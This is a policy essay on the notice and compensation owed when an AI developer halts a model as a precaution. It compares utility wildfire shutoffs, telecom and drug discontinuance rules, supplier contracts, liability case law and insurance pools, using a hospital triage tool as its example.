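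No one is exempt when a utility shuts off service to prevent a fire. Emergency services and other public safety partners can ask the company to delay the shutoff, but the company makes the final decision. A medical need would often stop a utility from disconnecting someone over a debt, but here it entitles that person only to practical help and extra efforts to deliver the warning. Patients who rely on the hospital's triage tool have a similar claim to help and warning, but the danger to others may be too great to keep the model running for them.

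### The shutoffs of October 2019

These rules were less complete when PG&E carried out three large shutoffs in the autumn of 2019. The first began on 9 October and affected about 729,000 customer accounts in 35 counties. The third affected about 941,000, and many customers were without power for nearly a week. Poirier, the administrative law judge in the case, ruled on what went wrong in *Presiding Officer's Decision on Alleged Violations of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2021).

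In its warnings, PG&E referred customers to its website for details, but the site was down or barely working for most of the first shutoff. Some of PG&E's maps were wrong, and its separate portals for emergency services and local governments were inaccessible at times. Over the three shutoffs, PG&E failed to warn about 50,000 customers, including about 1,100 on the medical baseline rate. That was only about 3% of the accounts it cut off, but a high overall success rate doesn't help someone whose breathing equipment stops without warning.

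One group in the case argued that people fleeing a wildfire that month also needed the site. The Public Advocates Office, which represents customers before the Commission, alleged that PG&E had failed to notify hospitals and fire departments, and sought a fine of nearly $166 million, according to ABC10 (2020).

Poirier set the penalty at $106 million. The CPUC said that bill credits PG&E had already given customers at the governor's demand offset $86 million of this. The remaining $20 million went towards more bill credits and a programme that provides backup batteries. The penalty was for carrying out the shutoffs badly, not for deciding to make them. California's Supreme Court later blocked a customer's lawsuit over the losses.

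The Commission tightened the rules in 2020 and 2021. Companies must now have enough website capacity for the busiest moment of a shutoff and hold a yearly exercise with the same staff and communication channels they would use in a real shutoff. They must also survey customers who have disabilities or other special needs about whether the warnings and support work, according to CPUC's *Evolution of PSPS Guidelines*.

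Large failures to notify customers have continued. In January 2025, Southern California Edison cut off 515,589 customers in two long shutoffs, including 16,941 on the medical baseline rate. CPUC's *Citation Issued Pursuant to Resolution WSEB-1* (2025) counts 184,960 missed warnings before power went off and 85,064 missed notices afterwards. Each customer should have received several messages, so these figures don't show how many people got no warning at all. Edison withheld about 13,000 of the later notices because fire had damaged the customers' homes.

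Edison also didn't tell emergency services when it expected to restore power fully, and its messages to customers gave a starting date but no hour. The Commission fined it $7.9 million, or at most about $29 for each missed message. Southern California Edison's *2026 PSPS Action Plan* (2026) adds measures to improve its notices, in response to a letter from the Commission's president.

An AI developer would find this harder. A power company can usually see dangerous weather coming days ahead and knows which building each meter serves, but the developer in the example learns of the danger at 5 pm and can't tell which hospitals use its service. Sending the messages should be easier, because the developer has to reach only a cloud platform and its other direct customers. But each intermediary has to pass the warning on, and a nurse won't get it if it stops at a vendor's billing department.

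### Telephones, medicines and banks

Under section 214 of the US Communications Act, a telephone company needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before it stops providing a service. It must also write to its customers as far in advance as possible, according to the FCC's *Discontinuance of Telecommunications and/or Interconnected VoIP Service*. The letter explains when and where service will end and how to object. The FCC's *When Your Telephone Company Discontinues Service* describes the main aim as giving people time to find another provider.

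In an emergency, such as a storm or the theft of copper cable, a telephone company can get permission after the service has been interrupted. FCC (2026) explains that the company must apply as soon as practicable, and no later than 65 days after the event that caused the interruption. The permission takes effect on the day the company applies, unless the FCC tells it otherwise within 15 days. Telephone companies filed 19 such applications over copper theft in 2025, up from 11 the year before.

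In March 2026 the FCC decided to let companies make an emergency stop permanent more easily, provided nobody has used or asked for the service for 60 days and an adequate replacement is available throughout the area. It refused a fast route to companies that ask for a permanent stop in their first emergency application, because customers would not have enough time to object. The new emergency rule had not taken effect when the Federal Register (2026) published it in April, and the FCC had not set an effective date.

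AI users need similar protection against a temporary halt that becomes permanent. A developer might stop an old model in an emergency, then decide a month later that repairing it isn't worth the money. The emergency would excuse stopping the model without notice, but not retiring it without giving users the usual time to move.

The FCC also requires traditional telephone companies to give direct notice to the firms that carry emergency calls before certain network changes, such as retiring copper lines. The telephone companies must also post a public notice, for example on their websites, but the rules on those changes don't require them to tell individual callers, so the firms that carry the calls have to protect callers. A developer that notified only software vendors would similarly rely on those vendors to protect users.

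Section 506C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires manufacturers of important drugs to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least six months before they permanently stop making one or interrupt production in a way likely to disrupt supplies. If six months is impossible, they must give notice as soon as practicable. The FDA publishes the information and can look for other supplies, for example by speeding up its review of another manufacturer. It can't force a company to keep making the drug, and the main penalty for failing to give notice is a public letter.

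Telling a central authority makes sense when users can't solve the problem individually. If all 41 hospital groups lose their triage tool, each can call in its own nurses, but a health department could see that several neighbouring emergency departments were in trouble and redirect ambulances. It could do so only if someone told it that those hospitals used the same model.

European law focuses on letting customers leave a supplier. Under the EU's Data Act, a cloud provider can't require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. The old provider then normally has 30 days to help complete the move and must keep the service running in the meantime. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months. After the move, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. These periods start when the customer decides to leave, so they offer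 little protection when the supplier halts the service.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to have tested exit plans for any outside technology that supports a critical function, and the plans must identify alternatives. Their contracts must also provide for a transition period in which the supplier continues the service. That period would be of little use if a government had banned the service, but the tested alternative would still work. A hospital regulator could require the same for a triage tool, and the test would have to cover sudden loss of the tool as well as an orderly move to an alternative.

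### What AI suppliers promise

AI companies make much firmer promises about retiring models than about halting them. In 2025, Anthropic's published policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Amazon promised Bedrock customers at least six months. OpenAI gave businesses a year's notice before it retired GPT-4-32k in June 2025, but only three months before it retired the preview version of GPT-4.5 that July.

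Sixty days is probably enough for a vendor already testing a second model, and six months would suit one that has to start from scratch and get the hospital's approval. Both are well short of the 12 to 18 months the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends.

| Supplier | Notice before retiring a model, 2025 | Notice before suspending access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Reasonable efforts; no minimum |
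| OpenAI | Three months to a year in the two cases above | Reasonable efforts; none required for urgent risks |
| Amazon's cloud | At least six months on Bedrock | Can suspend as soon as it gives notice |

The grounds for suspension differ too. Anthropic's clause on legal prohibitions, which NEPIC quotes, would cover the government order of June 2026. OpenAI's 2023 business terms were broader and let it suspend service without notice if there was a credible risk of harm to anyone outside the contract. A precautionary halt to protect third parties would fit that wording well.

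Amazon's standard cloud agreement requires Amazon to give a year's notice before discontinuing an important function of a service, unless giving that notice would create a security problem or break the law. A precautionary halt is most likely in these situations, so even a long notice period can fail to apply in an emergency.

Hospitals can negotiate for better terms. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises healthcare organisations to secure continued access while they move away from an AI supplier. A vendor can offer that when a contract ends, but it can't provide access to a model that the developer has switched off. It could more usefully promise to phone a named person on duty within ten minutes of receiving any warning, and to keep a second model ready.

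### Before, during and after a halt

People often use "notice" to mean only advance warning, which is the one kind of notice that gives an attacker more time. A message sent at the moment of the halt does not delay it, and neither does an estimate of when the service will return. An emergency can excuse a developer from giving advance warning, but it is rarely a good reason to stay silent for hours after the model has stopped.

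At 5 pm, the developer could tell users that it has stopped the model to investigate a security risk, that it has no reason to doubt the model's earlier answers, and that it expects to decide by 5 pm on Sunday. It could promise another update at 9 pm and include the number for critical users. None of this would help anyone find the weakness. Without the statement about earlier answers, nurses in the emergency department might feel they had to reassess every patient already in the queue.

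The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to notify users would begin only after an order. A developer can do better for critical users by preparing the message and contact list before any order. It also needs to publish updates somewhere that will stay online when every customer checks at once, which PG&E failed to do.

The expected length of a halt affects which fallback is best. In the hospital example, adding a second nurse in each of the six departments costs about $5,000 an evening at double pay. That is sensible for a weekend, but a 19-day halt like the one in June would cost about $96,000. If the hospital knew on Friday that the model would be unavailable for weeks, it could ask the vendor to switch to another model instead of renewing the overtime each day.

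The developer may not know when the service will return, as Anthropic didn't in June, when the government's letter gave no reasons. It can still give a range of times, as California allows power companies to do, and say what has to happen first. It should also keep sending updates even when nothing has changed. PG&E's *Your Guide to Public Safety Power Shutoffs* promises customers daily messages until their power is back.

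Users also need warning before the service returns, especially if the developer has changed the model. Fable 5 came back in July with a filter that blocked more harmless requests than before. Before nurses started using the triage tool again, its vendor would want to check that it still worked, preferably outside the busiest hours of the evening.

### What an hour of notice costs

A simple calculation can help decide whether to warn users before a halt. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let h be the chance per hour that an attack happens if the danger is real and the model is still running. Let L be the damage from such an attack, counting only what a halt would prevent. On average, giving d hours of notice then costs about

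p × h × L × d.

Notice is worth giving if it prevents more harm to users than the expected harm from keeping the service running in the meantime. That expected harm is roughly the chance of an attack in any given hour, multiplied by the damage the attack would do and the number of hours of notice. This formula works well for a few hours but overstates the expected harm over longer periods, because it adds up the hourly risks as if the same attack could happen more than once.

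In the hospital example, two hours' notice would let the group bring in its extra nurses before losing the tool. Without notice, 84 patients would arrive at its six departments in those two hours and face a growing queue. If the vendor's other 40 customers are the same size, that makes 3,444 patients. If the delay would kill one in 10,000 of them, and each death counts as a loss of $12 million (roughly the figure American regulators use to assess safety rules), the notice would save about $4.1 million on average. Letting businesses finish urgent work would save another $2 million, for a total of about $6 million.

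| | Mild danger | Severe danger |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is real (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of attack per hour if real (h) | 1% | 1% |
| Damage (L) | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Cost of each hour of notice | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Cost of two hours' notice | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Saving to users from two hours' notice | $6 million | $6 million |
| Better choice | Warn at 5 pm, halt at 7 pm | Halt and notify at 5 pm |

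With these numbers, the developer should give users notice before stopping the model if the danger is mild, and stop it at once if the danger is severe. The two choices are equally good when the damage is $3 billion. For the severe danger, they are also equally good if its probability of being real is 3% instead of 10%. On Friday evening, a developer with one credible message from a researcher can't reliably tell 3% from 10%, and its estimate of the damage could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

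The estimate of harm to patients is just as uncertain. If delayed care killed one patient in 1,000, giving notice would save about $43 million, which would justify waiting two hours even in the case of severe danger. Nobody has measured that rate for the sudden loss of an AI triage tool. A developer that assumed it was zero because it had heard of no deaths would also be guessing, and its guess would always favour stopping immediately.

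A public warning could also make an attack more likely. If it tripled the hourly chance of attack, the break-even damage would fall from $3 billion to $1 billion. The developer could reduce this effect by warning critical users privately, as California's power companies warn emergency services a day before they tell everyone else. But staff at 41 hospital groups would soon know, and the developer should assume the news would leak.

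More notice is not always better, even when the danger is mild. The hospital needs two hours' notice because its nurses take that long to arrive. Waiting until midnight would cost another $500,000 and prevent little further harm, since two nurses in each department can already keep the queue short. If nurses were on call half an hour away, only 21 patients would arrive at the group's departments before the nurses did, and the queue would have less time to grow, so an immediate halt would do much less harm.

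The developer can also give some users more notice than others. In the severe case, suppose it cuts off everyone else at 5 pm but keeps an approved list of hospital vendors connected until 7 pm, and that this carries a tenth of the danger of keeping everyone connected. Those two hours would cost $2 million on average and save patients about $4.1 million, so the delay would be worthwhile for the hospitals, though not for everyone. The developer can do this only if it knows which vendors serve hospitals, so a hospital that wants time to prepare in a severe emergency may gain more by getting its vendor onto that list than by negotiating a longer notice period.

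## Who should pay for a precautionary halt

Notice can reduce the hospital group's losses, but the group still has to pay overtime for the weekend, and a patient may come to harm before the extra nurses arrive. Under current American contracts and law, the group would almost certainly bear the overtime cost itself, and the patient might get no compensation.

The group can afford the overtime for a 48-hour halt, which costs about $24,000, less than it saves in ten evenings by employing fewer triage nurses. Second triage nurses on two evenings cost about $10,000 at double pay. The doctors have about 59 hours of postponed notes to finish, which adds $11,800 if their overtime costs $200 an hour. Reading every patient message takes 18 hours more than the two nurses have, which adds $2,200. Suppose also that one patient with a serious infection waits too long on Friday and needs $400,000 of further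 care.

### What the contracts pay

Cloud companies usually compensate customers for lost service with a service credit. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement*, this credit is the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy" when Bedrock is unavailable. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Service Level Agreement*, which covers a service for running customers' own models, sets the credit for some uses at 10% of a month's charges if the service was available less than 99.9% of the time, 25% if it was available less than 99%, and 100% if less than 95%.

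If the hospital's vendor had those terms, a 48-hour halt in a 30-day month would reduce availability to 93.3% and earn the vendor a full month's credit. Suppose the vendor pays the cloud platform $200,000 a month to serve its 41 hospital groups. Shared equally, the credit would give each group about $4,900, a fifth of its overtime costs. But Amazon applies these credits to the vendor's future bills, and the vendor may not have to pass them on. The vendor also might not qualify for a credit. An old version of Amazon's terms for rented computers, kept in AWS's *Prior Version(s) of Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement*, excluded outages that resulted from Amazon suspending a customer's access. A similar exclusion could apply to a deliberate halt.

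The developer's own terms are no more generous. Anthropic excludes liability for suspensions, lost profits and the "costs of procurement of substitute goods or services", so a vendor that rented another company's model for the weekend couldn't recover the cost from Anthropic. These limits apply to negligence as well as breach of contract, even when Anthropic could foresee the loss. OpenAI's 2023 *Business Terms* had a similar limit but lifted it for gross negligence, an extreme lack of care.

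Anthropic's cap has no such exception, but its terms for American customers follow California law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. A developer that halts a model in good faith probably isn't inflicting wilful injury, even if it knows that some users will lose money.

Suppliers also protect themselves against government orders. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend a customer if serving it is "prohibited by applicable law". American contract law usually has the same effect without such a clause, because it excuses a company from performing when a government order makes performance impracticable. The customer generally doesn't have to pay for service it didn't receive, but it gets no damages for the disruption.

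The June 2026 order barred only foreign nationals, so it fits Anthropic's clause imperfectly. An American hospital with only American staff could argue that the law never prohibited Anthropic from serving it. Anthropic could answer that it had no way to serve that hospital without also serving foreign nationals.

Hospitals can try to negotiate better terms with their vendors. Morgan Lewis recommends dividing liability by what caused the problem, considering whether to exempt patient-safety events from the liability cap, and requiring the vendor to carry insurance. NEPIC's briefing suggests that customers can negotiate remedies for a suspension mainly in larger deals. It also advises businesses not to promise their own customers more availability than their suppliers promise them. If vendors follow that advice, their contracts with hospitals will reflect the developer's limits on availability.

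### Why outsiders seldom win in court

Without a contract, the hospital would have to sue the developer for negligence. The economic loss rule would usually block its claim for overtime, because that loss is purely financial. The rule wouldn't block the patient's claim, because her injury is physical, but she would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care.

The California Supreme Court explained the economic loss rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A months-long leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles had driven thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses that lost customers sued the gas company. The court accepted that such losses were foreseeable but rejected the claims because it found no workable way to limit who could sue. If the businesses could sue, their suppliers might sue too, and then the suppliers' suppliers. California makes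 an exception for some special relationships, such as those in which a transaction was meant to benefit the person who lost money. A hospital that the developer had registered as a critical user might try to use that exception.

The patient's difficulty goes back to *H. R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928). The water company had contracted with the city of Rensselaer, New York, to supply water to its fire hydrants. When a building caught fire, the company learned of it but didn't provide enough water pressure. The fire spread and destroyed Moch's warehouse. New York's highest court ruled that Moch couldn't recover its loss. Judge Benjamin Cardozo found no sign that the company had agreed to be liable to every property owner in the city. He also distinguished a company that has "launched a force or instrument of harm" from one that has only withheld a benefit.

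A developer that switches off a model looks more like the second kind of company. But Cardozo also wrote that a hand "once set to a task may not always be withdrawn with impunity". The hospital cut its triage nurses because the model was doing part of their work, so its patients could argue that the developer had done more than withhold a benefit.

New York's highest court took an even stricter line after the 1977 blackout in New York City. Julius Strauss, a tenant with no running water, went to fetch some from the basement and fell on the dark stairs. He bought electricity for his apartment from Consolidated Edison, but his landlord bought the electricity for the stairs. Courts had already found the company grossly negligent, and a grocery chain with its own contract had won damages. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the court nevertheless held that the company owed Strauss no duty on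 the stairs, in order to keep liability for a city-wide blackout manageable. Judge Bernard Meyer dissented, arguing that the company should have to prove that such claims would be ruinous.

Courts in other states don't have to follow New York. Where they do, an emergency patient would have a weaker claim than Strauss, who was at least the company's customer for his own apartment.

The closest court case on a precautionary halt arose from California's power shutoffs to prevent wildfires. Anthony Gantner sued PG&E for $2.5 billion on behalf of people who lost power in autumn 2019. He argued that PG&E had made the shutoffs necessary by neglecting its grid for decades. In *Gantner v. PG&E Corp* (Liu, 2023), the California Supreme Court unanimously ruled that state law barred the suit because it would interfere with the Public Utilities Commission's supervision of utilities.

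Liu reasoned that the prospect of paying damages might distort a utility's judgment about whether to shut off power. A jury would also review decisions that the Commission already reviews. The Commission can fine a utility but can't award damages to customers, so some may never be compensated. Liu left that problem to the legislature. He also left open whether customers could sue a utility that had broken the shutoff rules.

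The same worry applies to AI developers, but the ruling depended on a statute and a regulator with detailed rules. No comparable regulator supervises AI halts, so if courts gave developers the same protection, a developer might pay nothing even when it had made the halt necessary.

A customer can sometimes recover more than its contract allows by proving gross negligence. Delta is trying to do this in its lawsuit against CrowdStrike over the faulty update of July 2024, which Delta says went out "without minimal testing", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta recovered slowly because its systems were outdated and it refused help. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue much of its case, including the gross negligence claim, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000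 canceled flights* (2025).

Even if Delta wins, it may recover little of the $500 million it says it lost. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to be in the "single-digit millions of dollars", according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*. The two sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike reported its results for the quarter ending 30 April 2026.

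Airline passengers also sued CrowdStrike, with which they had no contract, and a federal court in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025. According to CrowdStrike, the court ruled that the federal law deregulating airlines overrides state-law claims about airline services, even claims against an airline's supplier. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on 20 May without giving its own reasons. Because the deregulation law covers only airlines, the case offers little guidance on whether patients could sue an AI developer. In January 2026 another judge let Delta's passengers pursue some claims against the airline itself, according to Law360's *Bajra et al v. Delta Air Lines, Inc*.

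A patient could similarly sue her hospital if it had been careless, for example by having no workable plan for operating without the triage tool. NEPIC argues that the June shutdown made such halts a foreseeable risk, which would strengthen her case. But if the hospital had taken reasonable precautions, she would probably have no one to recover damages from.

### When a government orders the halt

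Under the doctrine of public necessity, officials who destroy private property to prevent a public disaster do not have to pay for it. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), San Francisco's chief official, John Geary, had ordered a house destroyed to stop a fire from spreading. Its owners complained that they could have rescued more of their goods if he had waited. California's Supreme Court ruled that Geary owed them nothing because he had acted in good faith in an apparent emergency.

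The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but courts rarely treat a temporary closure as a taking. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for more urgent work. The Supreme Court denied the owners compensation in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), partly because the government had never occupied or used the mines.

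In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. It said courts should instead weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action. A Mississippi tanning salon lost a similar claim in 2022 over a city's order to close during the Covid-19 pandemic.

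The hospital's claim would be weaker still because it doesn't own the model. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), Omnia had a contract to buy steel at a good price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken the steel but only frustrated Omnia's contract, so it owed Omnia nothing.

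Businesses harmed by a government action may get no compensation, even if the action was mistaken. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration warned people against certain tomatoes during a salmonella outbreak that investigators later linked mainly to peppers. Seaside Farm, a tomato grower in South Carolina, said it lost about $15 million. A federal appeals court rejected its suit in 2016 because federal law protects the government from negligence claims over officials' policy judgments. The judges worried that liability would discourage the agency from warning people in time.

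### Paying when nobody was careless

Private companies get less protection than governments when they sacrifice someone else's property in an emergency. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a storm struck Duluth, Minnesota, while a steamship was at Vincent's dock. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore out, and the waves drove the ship against the dock. Minnesota's Supreme Court agreed that the crew had acted sensibly but made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage, because it had saved its ship at the dock owner's expense.

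A shipowner who saves a ship by keeping it tied to someone else's dock in a storm may have to pay for damage to the dock. Similarly, a developer that halts a model to save itself from a ruinous attack might owe something to the hospitals it cuts off. The analogy is imperfect because the developer isn't using the hospitals' property, and strangers get much of the benefit of the halt. The analogy can also count against the hospitals. If the developer keeps the model running for them and an attacker uses it in the meantime, the hospitals are like the shipowner, and the attacker's victims are like the dock's owner.

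Some laws assign the cost in advance. The US Department of Agriculture pays farmers the market value of animals it destroys to stop a disease from spreading. During outbreaks of avian flu, it pays for birds it has to kill but not for those that have already died, which gives farmers a reason to report an infection early. In December 2024, after paying some poultry farms more than once, the department began requiring large farms that had already had an outbreak to pass a biosecurity audit to qualify again. The programme doesn't cover the income a farm loses while its sheds are empty, so a similar programme for AI would leave much of users' losses uncovered.

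European law on stranded air passengers is a better model for hospitals. Denise McDonagh was due to fly from Faro in Portugal to Dublin on 17 April 2010, but ash from an Icelandic volcano had closed the airspace. She got home a week later, after spending about €1,130 on food, lodging and transport. Under EU law, if extraordinary circumstances cause a cancellation, the airline doesn't owe fixed compensation but still has to provide meals and accommodation. Ryanair argued that the ash cloud was so exceptional that even this duty lapsed.

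In *McDonagh v. Ryanair* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice set no limit on how long the airline's duty to care for passengers with cancelled flights lasted or how much it might cost, although passengers could claim only expenses that were necessary, appropriate and reasonable. The judges thought airlines could foresee such costs and spread them through ticket prices.

A similar rule for AI would excuse a developer from paying for lost profits in a real emergency, but would make it pay for whatever keeps patients safe in the meantime, which might be extra triage nurses or another supplier's model. Patients, unlike McDonagh, who had a contract with the airline, have no contract with the developer, so a law would have to give hospitals the right to claim on their behalf.

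### What outage insurance covers in 2026

The hospital group's insurer would probably pay none of the group's $24,000 in overtime. Some cyber policies cover business losses from computer failures that weren't caused by an attack, and many of these also cover failures at a supplier. But this cover often begins only after an outage has lasted eight to twelve hours, and it usually carries a deductible that could easily exceed $24,000.

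A larger claim could fail for other reasons. Policies often cover only failures by suppliers the policyholder has a contract with, and the hospital has no contract with the developer. Many also require the failure to be unintentional, but a developer halts a model on purpose. Some exclude losses caused by government orders. A hospital that wants coverage for a halt should therefore ask its insurer to include it explicitly.

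Large insurance claims can also take years to resolve. Southwest Airlines has been disputing a claim with its insurer over a 2016 computer failure that affected about 475,000 customers. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* reports that in January 2026 a federal court interpreted the policy's definition of loss broadly, in the airline's favour. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer has refused to pay for losses from the CrowdStrike outage, arguing that others have already compensated the airline in full. CrowdStrike has offered settlements to some customers and expects its own insurance to cover them entirely.

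An insurer that pays a claim can sometimes recover the money from the company that caused the loss. Gross (2026), in *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery*, reports that Delaware's Supreme Court let insurers sue the software company Blackbaud for their policyholders' losses from a ransomware attack. After an AI halt, the insurer would probably be bound by the same contractual limits as the hospital or vendor it had paid.

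### Four ways to divide the cost

The law could leave the loss from a halt with users, or make the developer, the state or an insurance pool pay for it. The choice affects how readily a developer will stop a dangerous model. In the earlier example, where an attack would cause $10 billion in damage and a halt would cost users $100 million, halting is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an attack by more than one percentage point.

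The developer may calculate differently. Suppose the halt costs it $5 million in revenue, and an attack would cost it only $1 billion because victims couldn't recover the rest. Let q be the reduction in the chance of an attack, and H the amount the developer must pay users for halting. It then saves money by halting if

q × $1 billion > $5 million + H.

If H is zero, the developer halts once q exceeds 0.5%. If H is $100 million, it waits until q exceeds 10.5%.

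The table applies the four rules to the developer's decision and to the hospital's losses. In this example, each hospital group pays the first $5,000 of its overtime costs. The pool covers all of the remaining costs for groups that have practised their fallback within the past year, and half for other groups. The group in the table hasn't practised within that time, so the pool covers half.

| Rule | Developer halts if q exceeds | Who pays the $24,000 of overtime | Who pays the patient's $400,000 |
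|---|---|---|---|
| Users bear the loss | 0.5% | The hospital group | The hospital if it was careless; otherwise no one |
| Developer pays | 10.5% | The developer | The developer |
| State pays | 0.5% | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| Insurance pool pays | 0.5%, if a halt doesn't raise the developer's premium | The pool pays $9,500 and the group $14,500 | The pool |

Leaving the loss with users keeps the developer willing to halt and gives hospitals a strong reason to prepare, but it gives the developer less reason to make the model safe before release. Suppose extra testing costs $20 million and reduces the chance of having to halt the model that year from 50% to 25%. A developer that loses only $5 million from a halt would save $1.25 million on average, so avoiding halts wouldn't by itself justify paying for the tests. If the developer also had to cover users' $100 million loss, the tests would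 save it about $26 million on average. Leaving the loss with users is also unfair to patients, who can't choose the hospital's software or its staffing.

Making the developer pay would correct that incentive. *Application to File Amici Curiae Brief* (Lynch, Weissman and Davis, 2022) supported the customers in the Gantner case and cited Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which argues that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. The developer can test its model more cheaply than thousands of users can, but only the hospital can practise with its paper form. If the developer paid for everything, the hospital would have little reason to practise, and the developer would have a strong reason to leave the model running.

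A narrower duty avoids most of this reluctance. If the developer had to pay only for overtime at the vendor's 41 hospital groups, H would be about $1 million and the threshold would rise from 0.5% to 0.6%. With ten such vendors, the threshold would be about 1.5%. A duty to pay for patients' safety is therefore much less likely to delay a halt than a duty to pay for every business's lost work. A developer might still avoid the duty by refusing to sell to hospitals, so regulators would have to watch for that.

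Having the state pay makes sense when the public benefits from the halt, especially when the government orders it. This is fairer to patients than leaving them uncompensated, and it doesn't make the developer hesitate to halt. But taxpayers would pay for a risk that developers create and hospitals can reduce. Covering all $100 million of users' losses would also reward companies that had saved money by having no fallback. Officials, too, might hesitate to order a halt if the money came from their own agency's budget.

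An insurance pool can charge each side for the risks it controls. Developers would pay more if independent tests found weak safeguards, and hospitals would pay more if they had no tested substitute. A paper drill would probably cost less than the extra $9,500 that the group would have received for practising on time. Premiums should depend on these precautions, not on the number of halts, because a developer whose premium rose after each halt would have a reason to avoid the next one.

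The United States already compensates people injured by certain vaccines through a fund that manufacturers pay into, at 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. An AI pool could similarly pay the injured patient whether or not her hospital had prepared. She would still have to show that the delay made her condition worse, which can be difficult with an infection that was already serious when she arrived.

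Cost is probably a bigger obstacle. Under the earlier assumptions, a halt without notice costs the 41 hospital groups about $1 million in overtime and causes $4.1 million of expected harm to patients. If such a halt happened every two years and the pool covered both amounts, it would need about $2.6 million a year, or $62,000 for each group, before administrative costs. Developers could pay part of that. However, a halt would hit every group at once, so a new pool would need large reserves or a government guarantee.

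### Justified, mistaken and avoidable halts

Whether a developer pays for a precautionary halt should depend on whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, not on whether the danger turned out to be real. If a developer had to pay users $100 million whenever the danger proved false, halting over a danger with a 10% chance of being real would cost it $90 million on average. The developer would have a strong reason to wait for proof before halting, and to insist afterwards that a doubtful danger had been real.

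After a reasonable halt, ordinary businesses should therefore bear the cost of their own lost work and receive only a refund for the service they didn't get. The pool should cover patients' injuries and most of the cost of keeping critical services safe. This should apply whether the researcher's evidence proves right or wrong, because the hospital needed the same nurses either way.

The developer should pay, however, for losses caused by its own carelessness. If it ruled out the danger on Sunday but neglected to restore the model until Wednesday, it should pay the hospitals' costs for the extra three days. When a government orders a halt without adequate evidence, or makes it much broader than necessary, the government should compensate critical users, since the developer had no choice. The June 2026 order might be such a case, though few hospitals could have had losses to claim.

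Some halts are justified only because the developer was careless earlier. Gantner made a similar allegation about PG&E's grid. Suppose the developer in the hospital example had skipped a standard test that would have found the weakness before release. The developer should repay what the pool spent, but not in a way that makes it cheaper to keep the model running. A regulator could impose a $50 million penalty for skipping the test, whether or not the developer halted the model. Because the developer would owe the same amount either way, the penalty would encourage testing without discouraging a halt.

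For this to work, the regulator has to be able to find out about the skipped test even if no halt occurs. It could inspect test records before release and charge more if the developer had hidden the weakness. It would also need the power to order payments for users' losses, which California's utilities commission lacks. The pool could pay the patient before the investigation finishes and recover the $400,000 from the developer later.
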